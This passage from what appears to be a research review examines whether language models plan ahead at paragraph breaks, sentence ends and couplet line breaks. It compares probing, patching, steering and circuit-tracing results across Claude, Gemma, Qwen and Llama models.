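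The researchers take this as moderate evidence that Gemma plans fairly late, just before it needs the plan. However, the decoder is poorly suited to finding a plan that the model does not need yet. It lets the model continue from the activations at a given token, and halfway through a paragraph about blockchain, the natural continuation is more text about blockchain. Gemma's activations could therefore represent the second topic throughout the first paragraph without that topic appearing in the decoder's output. A probe trained to identify the second topic from the activations at each token would be a better test.

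The next paragraph was easier to read from tokens after the break than from the break itself. Similarity kept rising, as expected once the model had begun to write about the new topic. The double newline was the earliest useful position in this test for learning the topic before the model wrote about it. But the ordinary tokens before it belonged to the previous paragraph and those after it to the new one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the break from the effect of being about to change the subject.

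### Inserting a break somewhere else

To test whether the double newline itself triggers the lookahead, the researchers substituted it for other tokens, from ten tokens before the real break to ten after it. They then applied the continuation decoder at those positions and compared the results with the original second paragraph.

| Position of the double newline | Similarity to the second paragraph |
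|---|---|
| Five tokens early | 0.45 |
| At the real break | 0.62 |
| Five tokens late | 0.31 |

Without the replacement, the tokens before the break had averaged 0.12. A double newline that cuts the first paragraph short therefore seems to make much of the second topic appear early, probably because it marks the first paragraph as finished and the model moves on to the next topic in the request. Five tokens after the real break, the second paragraph has already begun. A double newline there may suggest that a heading has just ended or that a third paragraph is starting, so a lower similarity is unsurprising.

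The paper concludes that a double newline can cause the model to form a plan in certain cases but not in general. The effect depended heavily on where the double newline stood and varied widely between texts. The researchers inserted only double newlines. If a full stop or the words "Next topic:" had the same effect, the cause would be the end of the paragraph rather than the double newline itself.

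The results also contain an unexplained discrepancy. Replacing a double newline with a double newline at the real break changes nothing, so the result should match the 0.48 from the timing test, but it was 0.62. If the spreads given in the paper (0.15 and 0.14) are standard deviations over 20 texts, the gap is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The two tests may have used different texts or scored them differently. Comparing 0.45 in one test directly with 0.12 in the other is therefore risky, although their difference is more than twice as large as the discrepancy.

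### Which layers carry the topic

Another experiment tested which layers at the double newline matter for the next paragraph's topic. The researchers had a model write 50 words about cleaning a house, followed by 50 words about either polycystic kidney disease or monster trucks. They combined the activations at the break from the two versions, taking layers 1 to *K* from one and the rest from the other. Then they moved them into an empty context and checked which topic the model wrote about, keeping the best match among 64 samples for each topic.

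The paper doesn't name the model used in this part, but it reports 42 layers. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers and Llama 3.2 3B has 28, so the result almost certainly comes from Gemma. It should not be combined with the Llama scores as if they came from the same model.

Changing the source of the first 25 layers shifted similarity by less than 0.05. Layers 25 to 35 shifted it by 0.15 to 0.25, and the final layer added about 0.1. Pochinkov and colleagues attribute the final layer's effect to the choice of the next token and the larger effect of the middle layers to planning. The two are probably not fully separate, because the next token usually starts to be determined some layers before the last. Later tokens can therefore attend to an early version of "Monster" at layer 30, just as they could attend to a plan. The experiment also used only one pair of topics.

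### Outlines of whole documents

The closest evidence about plans longer than a paragraph comes from the start of the document. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model summarised each of Llama 3.2 3B's texts as an outline of at most five points, and SONAR encoded the outline as a vector. The researchers trained the same kind of linear map to predict this vector from the 3B model's activations at the newline after the prompt, before it had written anything.

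The decoded outlines matched the subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% shared even minimal details with the real outline. For a text on the discovery of *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species, the decoder produced "small-scale dinosaurs" and experiments at the University of Leeds. For one on student loans, it repeated "Increased Expenditure" until the end. An outline about waterfowl on the Pacific coast was more accurate, with points on habitats and conservation, although the order and most specifics were wrong.

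Even the 54% is weak evidence of a plan, because the prompts already contained a title and a list of topics. Llama may still have had an outline despite the missing details, because SONAR was built to encode sentences and the paper reports no test of how well it encodes and decodes a five-point outline. Without that test, we can't tell whether a poor result comes from Llama, the linear map or SONAR.

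The paper suggests, based on its later experiments, that long-range plans are really absent, rather than present but not decoded. Those experiments tested a different model at the boundary between two paragraphs, with a decoder that reveals only what comes next, so they provide little evidence about outlines. *Axes of planning in LLMs partial lit review*, a later post by one of the *ParaScopes* researchers, more cautiously describes the work as moderate evidence for planning at the scale of a paragraph, but not really at the scale of a document.

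### Sentence ends in larger models

Most of these experiments used models with 3 or 9 billion parameters. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, from the OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. It looked at the ends of sentences instead of paragraphs. Each model wrote 500 stories from the same prompt, "Write a long story", so a probe could not use differences between prompts to predict what came next.

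Another language model marked the main events in each story, an average of about 12 per story. It labelled each event according to whether something changed inside a character, between characters or in the outside world, and an event could have several labels. Three people checked the marked events in a sample of 30 stories and accepted 92% of them by majority vote. The researchers then trained linear probes on the activations at the end of each event to predict the labels of later events.

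They measured success by average precision, which is high when the probe ranks events that have a label above those that don't. A constant guess scores the label's frequency. For the next event, the probes scored between 0.64 and 0.75, 0.19 to 0.28 above a constant guess. The probes remained better than a constant guess for at least four events ahead in every model, and for up to nine in Gemma.

Jung and colleagues also included a control that *ParaScopes* lacks. They gave a separate embedding model the same text up to the same point and trained probes on its output. One version embedded the whole story so far, and another averaged the embeddings of its parts. This table shows how much higher the language model's activations scored on the next event than the better of these two versions.

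| Model | Probe on activations | Advantage over text alone |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.701 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.643 | 0.041 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.754 | 0.081 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.656 | 0.081 |

From the second event onwards, the activations did not reliably outperform both text probes. Much of the apparent lookahead over several events may therefore be inference from the story so far. For example, if two characters have quarrelled, a later change in their relationship is likely whether or not the model has planned one.

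The activations' advantage in predicting the next event is harder to dismiss. Some of it may come from the model's prediction of its next few words, as at paragraph breaks. But events were on average 344 characters apart, or roughly 60 words, so the next word often belonged to text before the event. However, an embedding is only one summary of a text. An embedding of just the last three sentences did better than both main text probes in three of the four models, though still worse than the activations. A stronger method of predicting the event from the same text might reduce the activations' advantage further.

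These results extend the evidence for lookahead to sentence ends and to larger models. They don't show that sentence ends are special, because Jung and colleagues saved activations only at the end of the prompt and at sentence boundaries, including line ends. A probe in the middle of a sentence might have predicted the next event just as well.

### Does the model use what is at the break?

Hanna and Ameisen object that decoding is not planning. This applies only in part to the continuation decoder, which puts the activations into a new run and changes what the model writes. But the new run gives the model nothing else to go on, whereas in the original text it could get the next topic from the request, the previous paragraph or the first words of the new one. The decoder therefore shows that a model can use the break when it has no alternative, but not that it normally does.

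The attention patterns in the 2024 study don't settle whether the second paragraph gets its topic from the break in normal use. The study combined the attention of all heads, averaged it over layers, and found that tokens attended almost exclusively to their own paragraph. If no token in the second paragraph could attend to anything before the break, the paragraph's topic would have to come from the break or from its own words. But the average can hide a few heads that attend to the request, and one such head could be enough to retrieve a topic.

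Swaps within a full context have so far given little support. Hanna and Ameisen found that moving all the activations at the end of one story prompt into another rarely carried over the first story's animal. In rhyming couplets, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme at the line break in many models, but changing the activations there had almost no effect except in Gemma 3 27B. Neither experiment involved paragraphs. An equivalent test for paragraphs would swap the activations at the double newlines of two texts while each run keeps its own request and first paragraph. *Axes of planning in LLMs partial lit review* lists more causal experiments as future work.

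Jung and colleagues did intervene in full stories. They took the direction their probe used to predict a social event (a change between characters) and added it to OLMo's activations as it wrote. At the second-highest strength they tried, adding the direction raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points. Subtracting it lowered the share by 24 points. A direction learned from sentence ends can therefore influence what happens later in a story. But the researchers applied it at the last prompt token and every token after that, so the effect can't be attributed to sentence ends specifically. The intervention may also have made the whole text more social without changing any representation of the next event.

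The same method failed in Gemma 4 31B, even though its activations had predicted the next event best. Weak steering had no clear effect. Stronger steering in either direction reduced social events, and at the two highest strengths every story broke down into text with no recognisable events.

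## Is the rhyme of a couplet planned at the line break?

Rhyming couplets give a cleaner test of planning than paragraphs. The last word of the first line limits which words can end the second, researchers can check the rhyme with a pronouncing dictionary, and several words separate the line break from the rhyme. If a model has chosen its rhyme by the line break, changing the activations there should change how the next line ends. Researchers have tried this on more than 20 models, and the ending clearly changed in only three: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

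### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". The model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, with features for the right sound and features for the topic combining at the end of the line to favour "rabbit". To test this, they traced "rabbit" back through a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, each of which can contribute to several later layers.

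An important part of the trace ran through the newline after the first line. Features at "it", the last word of that line, activated features for rhyming sounds such as "it" and "eet". These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features fed into features at the end of the second line that made the model write "rabbit".

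To test this account, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features. The model then often ended the line with "habit" instead, and the words before it changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The researchers also traced the word "like" back to the "rabbit" features, which had activated features for making comparisons. The planned word therefore helped determine the words before it, so this example meets Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for both forward and backward planning.

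The researchers next intervened at one token at a time, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. The final word's probability changed only when they intervened at the newline. Suppression could have no effect at other tokens, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the newline. But injecting "green" changed the model's activations at every token, and it still affected the final word only at the newline.

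The word "it" may still matter despite this result, because the trace starts there and the sweep tested features for whole words, not for the sound the model has to match. In open models, changing the last word of the first line is the most reliable way to change the rhyme.

Finally, the researchers injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into 25 randomly sampled poems. The model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time, even when this ruined the rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

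The 70% figure measures how well an injected word controls the ending, not how often Haiku plans without help. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have missed these features, or Haiku may not have planned. The sweep over positions covers just one poem, so the claim that only the newline matters has much less evidence than the claim that injection works.

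### What probes find at the newline

Ma and Rui looked for similar planning in open models, using probes and patching instead of transcoders. On ordinary text, used as a control, their probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than token frequencies did. Probes at the newline in a couplet predicted the rhyme far better, although it comes about as far ahead.

This control shows that couplets differ from ordinary text, but not that the model has a plan. The first line already narrows down the rhyme. If that line ends in "fright", a probe that detects this word can guess "night" or "light" and easily do better than a guess based on token frequencies, even if the model has computed nothing about the second line.

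Comparing positions within the couplet is more informative. If only distance mattered, probes should do better at tokens closer to the rhyme at the end of the second line. In the largest model of each family (Qwen3 32B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B), probes instead did much better at the last word of the first line and at the newline than at the tokens that followed. Readable information about the rhyme was therefore concentrated at the end of the first line, at both its last word and the line break.

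Ma and Rui measured the effect of model size by comparing probe accuracy at the newline with probe accuracy at the first token of the second line, using the layer where the gap was largest. In Gemma 3, the gap grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, it was statistically indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest model of each family. Choosing the layer with the largest gap inflates all these figures somewhat, but it doesn't explain why large models differ from small ones.

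### Swapping the activations at the newline

In their patching experiment, Ma and Rui used five pairs of first lines that mean nearly the same thing but end in different sounds, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the same line with "fear". While the model processed one line, they replaced its activations at a single token with those from the other line. They then sampled 20 completions per pair and counted how many rhymed with the other line.

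The listed prompts also supply the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". These words were the same in both versions, so the swap could not work by changing the next token, and any effect of the newline had to last beyond them.

Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers. In the early layers, swapping the activations at the rhyme word usually changed the rhyme, but swapping those at the newline did not. This reversed around layer 30. At layer 33, swapping the newline activations produced the other rhyme in 63% of completions (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui call this a handoff, in which information about the rhyme moves from the rhyme word to the newline, and later tokens get it from the newline.

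Swapping the comma before the newline or the first words of the second line had almost no effect, even though those words are closer to the rhyme than the newline is. So distance from the rhyme can't explain the line break's influence in this model.

In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, swapping the activations at the rhyme word worked well, but swapping them at the newline had almost no effect at any layer. A further test replaced the newline's activations in all layers at once, so that later layers could not restore the old rhyme from the original word. This produced the other rhyme in 67% of completions in Gemma 3 27B and in at most 7% in each of 13 other models.

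Steering led to the same conclusion. Ma and Rui computed steering vectors from 100 lines for each of ten rhyme sounds and added them at the newline. When they did this between layers 30 and 40 of Gemma 3 27B, the new rhyme appeared 85–95% of the time. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, the effect was no greater than noise.

### Steering 23 models at a single token

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most came in both base and instruction-tuned versions. The researchers computed steering vectors for 20 pairs of rhyme sounds, using 85 lines per sound. They added each vector at one token, either the last word of the first line or the newline, and had the model write 1,000 couplets from new first lines.

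Steering at the last word worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. In most models, it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering. Steering at the newline had a strong effect only in both versions of Gemma 2 9B and both versions of Gemma 3 27B, where it was slightly weaker than at the last word.

Changing the last word of a couplet by steering is weak evidence of planning. Steering would change the rhyme even in a model that looks it up only at the end of the second line, because it changes the sound the model looks up. Steering at the newline could work the same way if the newline merely stores that sound. Better evidence would show that the rhyme influences the words before it, or that the newline can determine a particular word.

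Maar and colleagues tested whether the rhyme influences the words before it. They removed the first line and the final word from finished couplets and had the model supply the final word again. If an "-ick" rhyme shaped the line "And stood for years, enduring every", a model given only those words should be more likely to write "trick". In all 23 models, the regenerated word had the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering toward a different rhyme led to that rhyme at similar rates, so the shared topic of the two lines is unlikely to explain the whole result.

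This suggests some backward planning, although Hanna and Ameisen found little of it in Qwen3. In their test, a steered model was no more likely to reach the new rhyme from a line written under steering than from the original line. Most of Maar and colleagues' results also come from steering at the last word, so they are better evidence of planning in general than of planning at the break. But steering at the newline gave comparable scores in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

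Another experiment tested whether the newline can determine a particular word. It used a first line ending in "tight" and vectors meant to favour "night" over "light", or the reverse. Both words rhyme with "tight", so a change in the rhyme sound could not decide between them. Steering at the newline changed the probability of a word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. The effect may come partly from the topic. The researchers computed the vectors from lines that strongly suggested one word or the other, so a vector for "night" might simply make the line more about darkness.

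Maar and colleagues also examined features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that, like a transcoder, breaks activations into interpretable features. One feature in Gemma 2 9B responds to words that rhyme with "night". In couplets with this rhyme, it was also active at the newline after the first line, but not at the newline after the second. Both lines end in the same sound, so the feature should have been active at both newlines if the model automatically copied each line's final sound there. Gemma 2 9B seems to store the sound at the newline only when a rhyme is still to come. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not active at newlines, which is consistent with steering there having no effect on that model.

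Even Gemma 3 27B does not depend on the newline alone. The model still rhymed well when researchers blocked attention to either the newline or the last word, and did poorly only when they blocked both. Its lines led up to the rhyme most strongly when neither was blocked, so both tokens seem to contribute.

### Models with fewer than three billion parameters

Jacopin's first position sweep used four-line poems that stopped just before the last rhyme. In one, the third line ended in "about" and the fourth began "And found a hidden passage". He suppressed features for the "-out" sound and injected a feature for "around" at each token in turn. In Gemma 2 2B, the probability of "around" stayed near 5 in 100 million except when he injected the feature at the last token, which raised it to 46%. In Llama 3.2 1B, a similar sweep raised the probability of "that" to 78%.

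In July 2026 he issued a correction stating that the newline has no causal effect in either model. This matters because a feature injected right before the rhyme can directly raise the probability of the word it represents, which would work equally well in a model that never plans.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the experiments behind the correction and adds two small Qwen3 models. As a control, Jacopin injected randomly chosen features. In most trials, these also had their largest effect at the end of the prompt, though that effect was far smaller. The position of the peak therefore mainly shows where an injection has the shortest route to the output.

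A prompt that stops just before the rhyme also leaves the model nothing to plan. In another test, Jacopin ended the prompt at the newline, so that the model had to write the whole last line. Injecting a word at the newline made it the first word of that line in 703 of 720 lines from Gemma 2 2B, but did not redirect the rhyme about six words later. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out."

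The features may also have been the wrong ones. Jacopin had selected them for the words they promote, so he could have missed a plan encoded in another form. His last experiment avoids this problem with patching. He took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, and replaced all of one poem's activations at the following newline with those from the other poem.

In 1,260 lines from Gemma 2 2B, the other poem's rhyme appeared 11 times, compared with 4 times without the swap. The difference is not statistically significant. The model produced the rhyme its own prompt called for in only about 30% of lines, so even a complete transfer might not have produced the other poem's rhyme much more often than that, but it appeared in less than 1% of lines. Jacopin could not repeat the test on Llama 3.2 1B because that model rhymed too rarely on these prompts.

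Nainani, Watts and colleagues (*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, 2025) gave Claude's carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. The model continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." To count as evidence of planning, a feature had to promote a word that came later in the output. Suppressing the feature in advance also had to remove that word and change both the next token and at least one token in between. No feature met these conditions. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the final step, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion, such as "had to grab". Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model improvised the rhyme.

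One poem is little evidence, and Nainani and colleagues' conditions for planning would miss a plan that affects only the last few words before the rhyme. But their method found planning when the same model wrote code. It classified 13 of 60 programming tasks as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the rest unclassified. In the three planned cases they describe in detail, the earliest planning features were at the word "sorted", the word "find" and a tab that opened a line of code. Only the tab resembles a boundary token, so planning in code doesn't seem to require one.

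### How a readable rhyme can go unused

In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, a probe can predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the newline, but swapping those activations hardly ever changes the rhyme. The newline may hold a copy of information about the first line's last word that later tokens don't use. Suppose some attention heads routinely fetch information about the preceding word. At the newline they fetch information about "fright", and a probe trained on couplets learns that lines ending in "fright" are often followed by lines ending in "night". At the end of the second line, other heads get the sound directly from "fright". The probe then predicts the rhyme correctly even though the newline played no part in producing it.

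Ma and Rui's probes at the last word of the first line were most accurate in early layers, where the vector still mainly encodes which word is there. This suggests that knowing the word is enough to predict the rhyme fairly well. A copy of that word at the newline could therefore produce a good probe score before the model has chosen a rhyme.

Jacopin swapped the newline vectors between paired poems whose text before the newline differed by only one word. The two vectors had a cosine similarity as low as 0.925, so the newline encoded something about that word. The swap had a small effect on the next token. With it, the new line began with the last word of the other poem's third line 33 times, compared with 4 times without it. But the rhyme did not change to match the other poem.

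The copy at the newline might also be a backup. Gemma 3 27B can rhyme using either the last word or the newline. If Llama 3.1 70B normally uses the last word but can fall back on the newline, swapping only the newline would not reveal the backup. Blocking attention to the last word would reveal it, but Maar and colleagues report that test only for Gemma 3 27B.

### Why do only some models respond at the newline?

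The table shows how often an intervention produced the new rhyme or word. The patching results come from Ma and Rui, except for Gemma 2 2B, which Jacopin tested. The steering results come from Maar and colleagues.

| Model | Size | Method | At the last word of the line | At the newline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not published | Injecting word features | No effect (one poem) | 70% (25 poems) |
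| Gemma 3 | 27B | Patching all layers | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B to 12B | Patching all layers | 37–90% | 0–1% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 32B | Patching all layers | 1–76% | 1–7% |
| Llama 3 | 1B to 70B | Patching all layers | 59–87% | 0–2% |
| Gemma 2 | 2B | Patching all layers | Not tested | 1% |
| Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 | 9B and 27B | Steering | Strong | Strong, but slightly weaker |
| 19 other models | 1B to 32B | Steering | Works | Weak or absent |
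| Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 | 0.6B to 2B | Injecting word features | No effect | No effect on the rhyme |

Differences in method may explain part of the contrast with Claude. In Llama 3's smallest model, patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme 59% of the time, but injecting word features at the equivalent word had no effect. A sweep with word features can therefore miss a position the model relies on, so the last word may matter in Claude too, even though the sweep found an effect only at the newline. Patching would test this, but the published experiments on Claude's couplets used only features. Jacopin also notes that the Claude study does not report the strength of its injections, and in his own experiments the best strength varied 25-fold between setups.

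Differences in method are less likely to explain why the open models differ, because the same procedures gave different results in different models. Jacopin does caution that steering every model at 1.5 times the average difference between two rhyme sounds may disturb some models much more than others, since that difference had a length of 4.0 in a small Llama model and 116 in Gemma 2 2B. However, patching has no strength to set, and it also showed Gemma 3 27B to be different from the other models.

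Size seems to matter within Gemma 3, where the newline rate rises from zero at 12 billion parameters to 67% at 27 billion. Jacopin considers his negative results consistent with a size threshold above the models he tested. But no single threshold explains all the results, because Gemma 2 9B responds at the newline and Llama 3.1 70B does not. Probe accuracy also rises with size, but it doesn't reliably predict causal effect. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, probes can read the rhyme at the newline, but there is almost no causal effect.

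Both open models that respond belong to Google's Gemma families, so something in their design or training may encourage this use of the newline. But that can't be enough by itself, because the smaller Gemma 3 models don't respond. These families differ in their training data, tokenizers and architecture, and none of these studies varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

Tokenization is the easiest of these differences to check, and it does not seem to explain the results. Gemma 3 has a separate newline token, which might make storing a rhyme easier than the merged comma and newline in Qwen3 and Llama 3. But Gemma 3 12B uses the same tokenizer as Gemma 3 27B and shows no effect. The example lines that Maar and colleagues print for steering have no final comma to merge with the newline, yet Qwen3 and Llama 3 still respond weakly or not at all. Maar and colleagues also repeated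 their main analysis using only first lines whose last word is a single token in every model, and the results barely changed.

The small number of prompts is a more serious limit on the patching results. In Gemma 3 27B, the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across the five pairs of lines. Sampling 20 completions per pair makes each pair's rate more precise, but it doesn't show how the model behaves on other lines. If a model ignores the newline in all five pairs, it could still use it in up to 45% of similar pairs, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45). Maar and colleagues tested 20 pairs of rhyme sounds, so it is unlikely that newline use this frequent was missed in the models they tested. They did not test Llama 3.1 70B, where the main support for the patching result is Ma and Rui's own steering check with ten rhyme sounds.

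## How does the rhyme reach the words that use it?

When the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", attention heads must carry the word's sound to the end of the second line before the model can write "night". They can copy it directly from "fright", or other heads can first copy it to the newline, where later tokens can attend to it. The few models that respond to changes at the newline must be able to use that copy. In the small models that Jacopin tested, such changes affected the next word but not the rhyme. Researchers have traced parts of both routes to individual heads and features.

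### From the rhyme word to the newline

Ma and Rui looked in Gemma 3 27B for the heads that copy the rhyme to the newline. Because the newline takes over from the rhyme word at about layer 30, they measured each head's attention from the newline to the rhyme word in layers 27 to 45. Two heads in layer 28 and one in layer 30 directed almost all their attention to the rhyme word, with weights between 0.95 and 0.99. Several others had weights between 0.35 and 0.55.

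An attention weight shows where a head gets its input, but not whether its output affects the rhyme. To test that, the researchers used path patching, which changes the information on one route through the network and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, one pair of lines ends in "fright" and "fear". The researchers first run the model on the "fright" line, replace the activations at that word with those for "fear", and record what the chosen heads write at the newline. They then run the model on the "fright" line again with the rhyme word unchanged, and insert only the recorded outputs at the newline. If the second line now rhymes with "fear", information about the new sound must have travelled from the rhyme word through those heads to the newline, and from there to the second line.

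Patching the five heads that attended most to the rhyme word (three in layer 28 and two in layer 30) produced the other rhyme in 57% of completions. Replacing the newline's entire residual stream at the best layer had produced it in 63%, so the five heads recovered about 90% of that effect. Patching randomly chosen heads recovered none of it.

The 90% figure is approximate. In a simpler test, Ma and Rui inserted the outputs of the same five heads from an ordinary run on the "fear" line, and the other rhyme appeared in 46% of completions, or 73% of the full effect. The paired prompts differ only in the rhyme word, so the two methods should insert nearly the same outputs. Each rate comes from 100 completions of the same five pairs, so much of the gap between 46% and 57% is probably chance.

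Changing a single head had no measurable effect, and in the simpler test changing the top two or three together did almost nothing. The heads may be redundant. If one head carries "fear" while four others still carry "fright", the model will probably still use the old rhyme. Path patching worked less well with more heads, falling to 32% with fifteen, which is harder to explain.

Swapping the outputs of feed-forward layers at the newline never produced the other rhyme. This suggests the model copies the sound from the rhyme word to the newline, which looks more like separator storage than a plan. But feed-forward layers could still turn the copied sound into candidate words, like the "rabbit" and "habit" features at the newline in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Swapping their outputs alone might have failed because the five heads were still copying the old sound to the newline.

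These experiments show that inserting a different rhyme at the newline can change the rhyme Gemma 3 27B writes, but they don't show that the model needs the newline to rhyme. It still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked all attention to the newline. Ma and Rui leave open whether later tokens normally get the rhyme from the newline or do so only when researchers have inserted a different rhyme there.

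### From the newline to the second line

Maar and colleagues traced the next part of the route in a different model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They steered the newline towards a new rhyme at layer 27, then looked for tokens around the middle of the second line where this strongly changed the model's prediction. Two attention heads, one in layer 30 and one in layer 31, accounted for most of the change.

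To measure how much these two heads contribute, the researchers ran the model without steering and replaced only the two heads' outputs with those from the steered run. They then compared the logits (raw scores before conversion to probabilities) of two possible next tokens, one from the steered continuation and one from the unsteered. In the first couplet below, the steered token's logit was 2.6 below the other's without steering and 5.48 above it with steering. Replacing the two heads' outputs alone put it 4.61 above, recovering (4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6), or 89%, of the effect.

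| First line ends in | Second line so far | Without steering | With steering | Effect recovered by two heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brick | And stood for years, enduring | every trick | sun and rain | 89% |
| pain | Now he's laid upon the floor, | in vain | quite sick | 59% |
| wing | Soaring above | where true joy will sing | bathed in golden light | 93% |
| height | Echoing whispers of legends, though the | day and the night | ages they sing | 66% |

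In these four examples, the tokens that changed came one to four words before the rhyme. In the first couplet, the heads helped the model choose "sun" over "every", two words before "rain". Information from the end of the first line therefore affects the words that lead up to the rhyme, as backward planning requires.

The two heads attend only to the last word of the first line and the newline after it. They do this throughout the second line, but usually affect the prediction only near the end of the line. Feed-forward layers 30 to 39 then turn the sound into predictions of particular words.

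In Gemma 2 9B, the direct route and the route through the newline end in the same two heads. This may be why steering at the newline works slightly less well than steering at the last word. When researchers change only the newline, the heads can still get the old sound from that word.

Four couplets are a very small sample, and Maar and colleagues don't know whether other models also rely on so few heads. Their study covers how the rhyme leaves the newline in Gemma 2 9B, while Ma and Rui's covers how it reaches the newline in Gemma 3 27B, so neither covers the whole path in one model.

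### Fetching the rhyme late

Qwen3 models seem to rely on the direct route. For each of five model sizes, Hanna and Ameisen collected up to 100 couplets that the model had completed with a correct rhyme, then traced the rhyming word back through transcoder features.

In one couplet from Qwen3 14B, the first line is "Fury burns where calm once stayed," and the second is "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model starts the second line with little sign of planning. Partway through, features that detect an approaching line end become active. They cause attention heads to attend back to the end of the first line, where other features mark the line ending. The heads carry features for the sound "-ayed" from there into the second line, and these features stay active until the model writes "laid". Line-end features then make the model finish the line.

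Hanna and Ameisen tested the steps separately. When they amplified the approaching-end features fivefold near the start of the second line, every model except the smallest produced a rhyme more than two tokens early. Some kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". In the larger models, suppressing these features reduced rhyming about as much as suppressing the line-end features did, but the text remained fluent.

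They also identified the five heads in each model whose attention to the end of the first line fell most when they suppressed these features. They then left the features intact and redirected those heads' attention from the line end to the start-of-text token. Rhyming accuracy fell well below its original level but stayed 20 to 30 points higher than with the features suppressed. The five heads therefore carry much of the rhyme information, but probably not all of it.

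In this circuit, the model therefore retrieves the rhyme from the end of the first line. It doesn't need to have chosen a rhyming word by the time it reaches the break.

The last word of the first line, rather than the newline, provides both the mark that attracts attention and the sound to copy. The line-end features usually respond just before a newline, and Hanna and Ameisen selected those active on that last word. The last word's role also fits the patching results for the larger Qwen3 models, where it mattered and the newline had almost no effect.

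### Do the words in between lead up to the rhyme?

At the end of a couplet's first line, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for that line's sound and amplified those from a couplet with a different sound. Qwen3 14B then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for correct rhymes without steering. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning because a representation at the end of the first line determines how the second line ends. They tested backward planning separately, since a model can retrieve a rhyme early enough to use it without preparing for it.

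Steering also changed the words in between. The researchers measured this by counting how many opening tokens the steered line shared with the original. In the 8B and 14B models, steering made the two lines diverge earlier than random sampling did. In the two smallest models, the lines diverged no earlier with steering than with sampling.

Steering changes the words in the line, but those changes may not help the model reach the new rhyme. If the model had prepared for that rhyme, the steered line should make it easier to reach. The researchers removed the last word from both the steered line and the original, then had the model supply a last word for each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often with either line. They conclude that Qwen3 shows no strong backward planning in couplets, although the 8B and 14B results lean slightly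 towards it.

Maar and colleagues reached a different conclusion from their regeneration test. All 23 models, including the Qwen3 models, recovered the original rhyme from the second line alone more often than chance. They estimated chance from how often the same lines led to words from the other rhyme families.

In one of their examples from Gemma 2 9B, the first line ended in "brick" and the unsteered model continued with "And stood for years, a testament to stick". With steering towards "-ore", it wrote "And stood for years, a testament to yore". The rhyme changed but the words before it did not, so those words were not tailored to either ending. In another example, "enduring every trick" became "enduring sun and rain". Here the words before the rhyme changed too, and "sun and" makes "rain" much more likely.

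### Why the two tests disagree

The tests differ in where the model can get information about the rhyme. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the first line is still there and the steering is still on, so the model can get the new rhyme directly from the end of that line. A helpful lead-up in the second line may add too little to notice. In the regeneration test, the model can get information about the rhyme only from the second line, so even slight preparation there can show up.

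The two studies also use different comparisons. Hanna and Ameisen test whether a line written for the new rhyme is better than one written for the old rhyme. Maar and colleagues test only whether a line leads to its own rhyme more often than to other rhymes. A model could pass the second test if its lines only weakly favored their own rhymes and most could still end in many ways.

The steering methods also differed. Hanna and Ameisen used a simple rule to find rhyme features, and they estimate that it missed many of them. Their steering therefore probably left some of the original sound in place, which would make the steered lines less distinct from the originals. Maar and colleagues used steering vectors that did not depend on finding individual features.

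So the results may conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. A model that retrieves the rhyme late can still adjust the few words before it. Hanna and Ameisen found signs of this in Qwen3 14B. In a minority of its couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as "night", became active before the model wrote a phrase like "in the night".

They amplified features of this kind while the models continued fragments of children's stories. Amplifying a feature for "night" changed "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". Amplifying one for "dream" produced phrases such as "recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs contained the feature's word, stayed coherent and adapted the phrase before that word.

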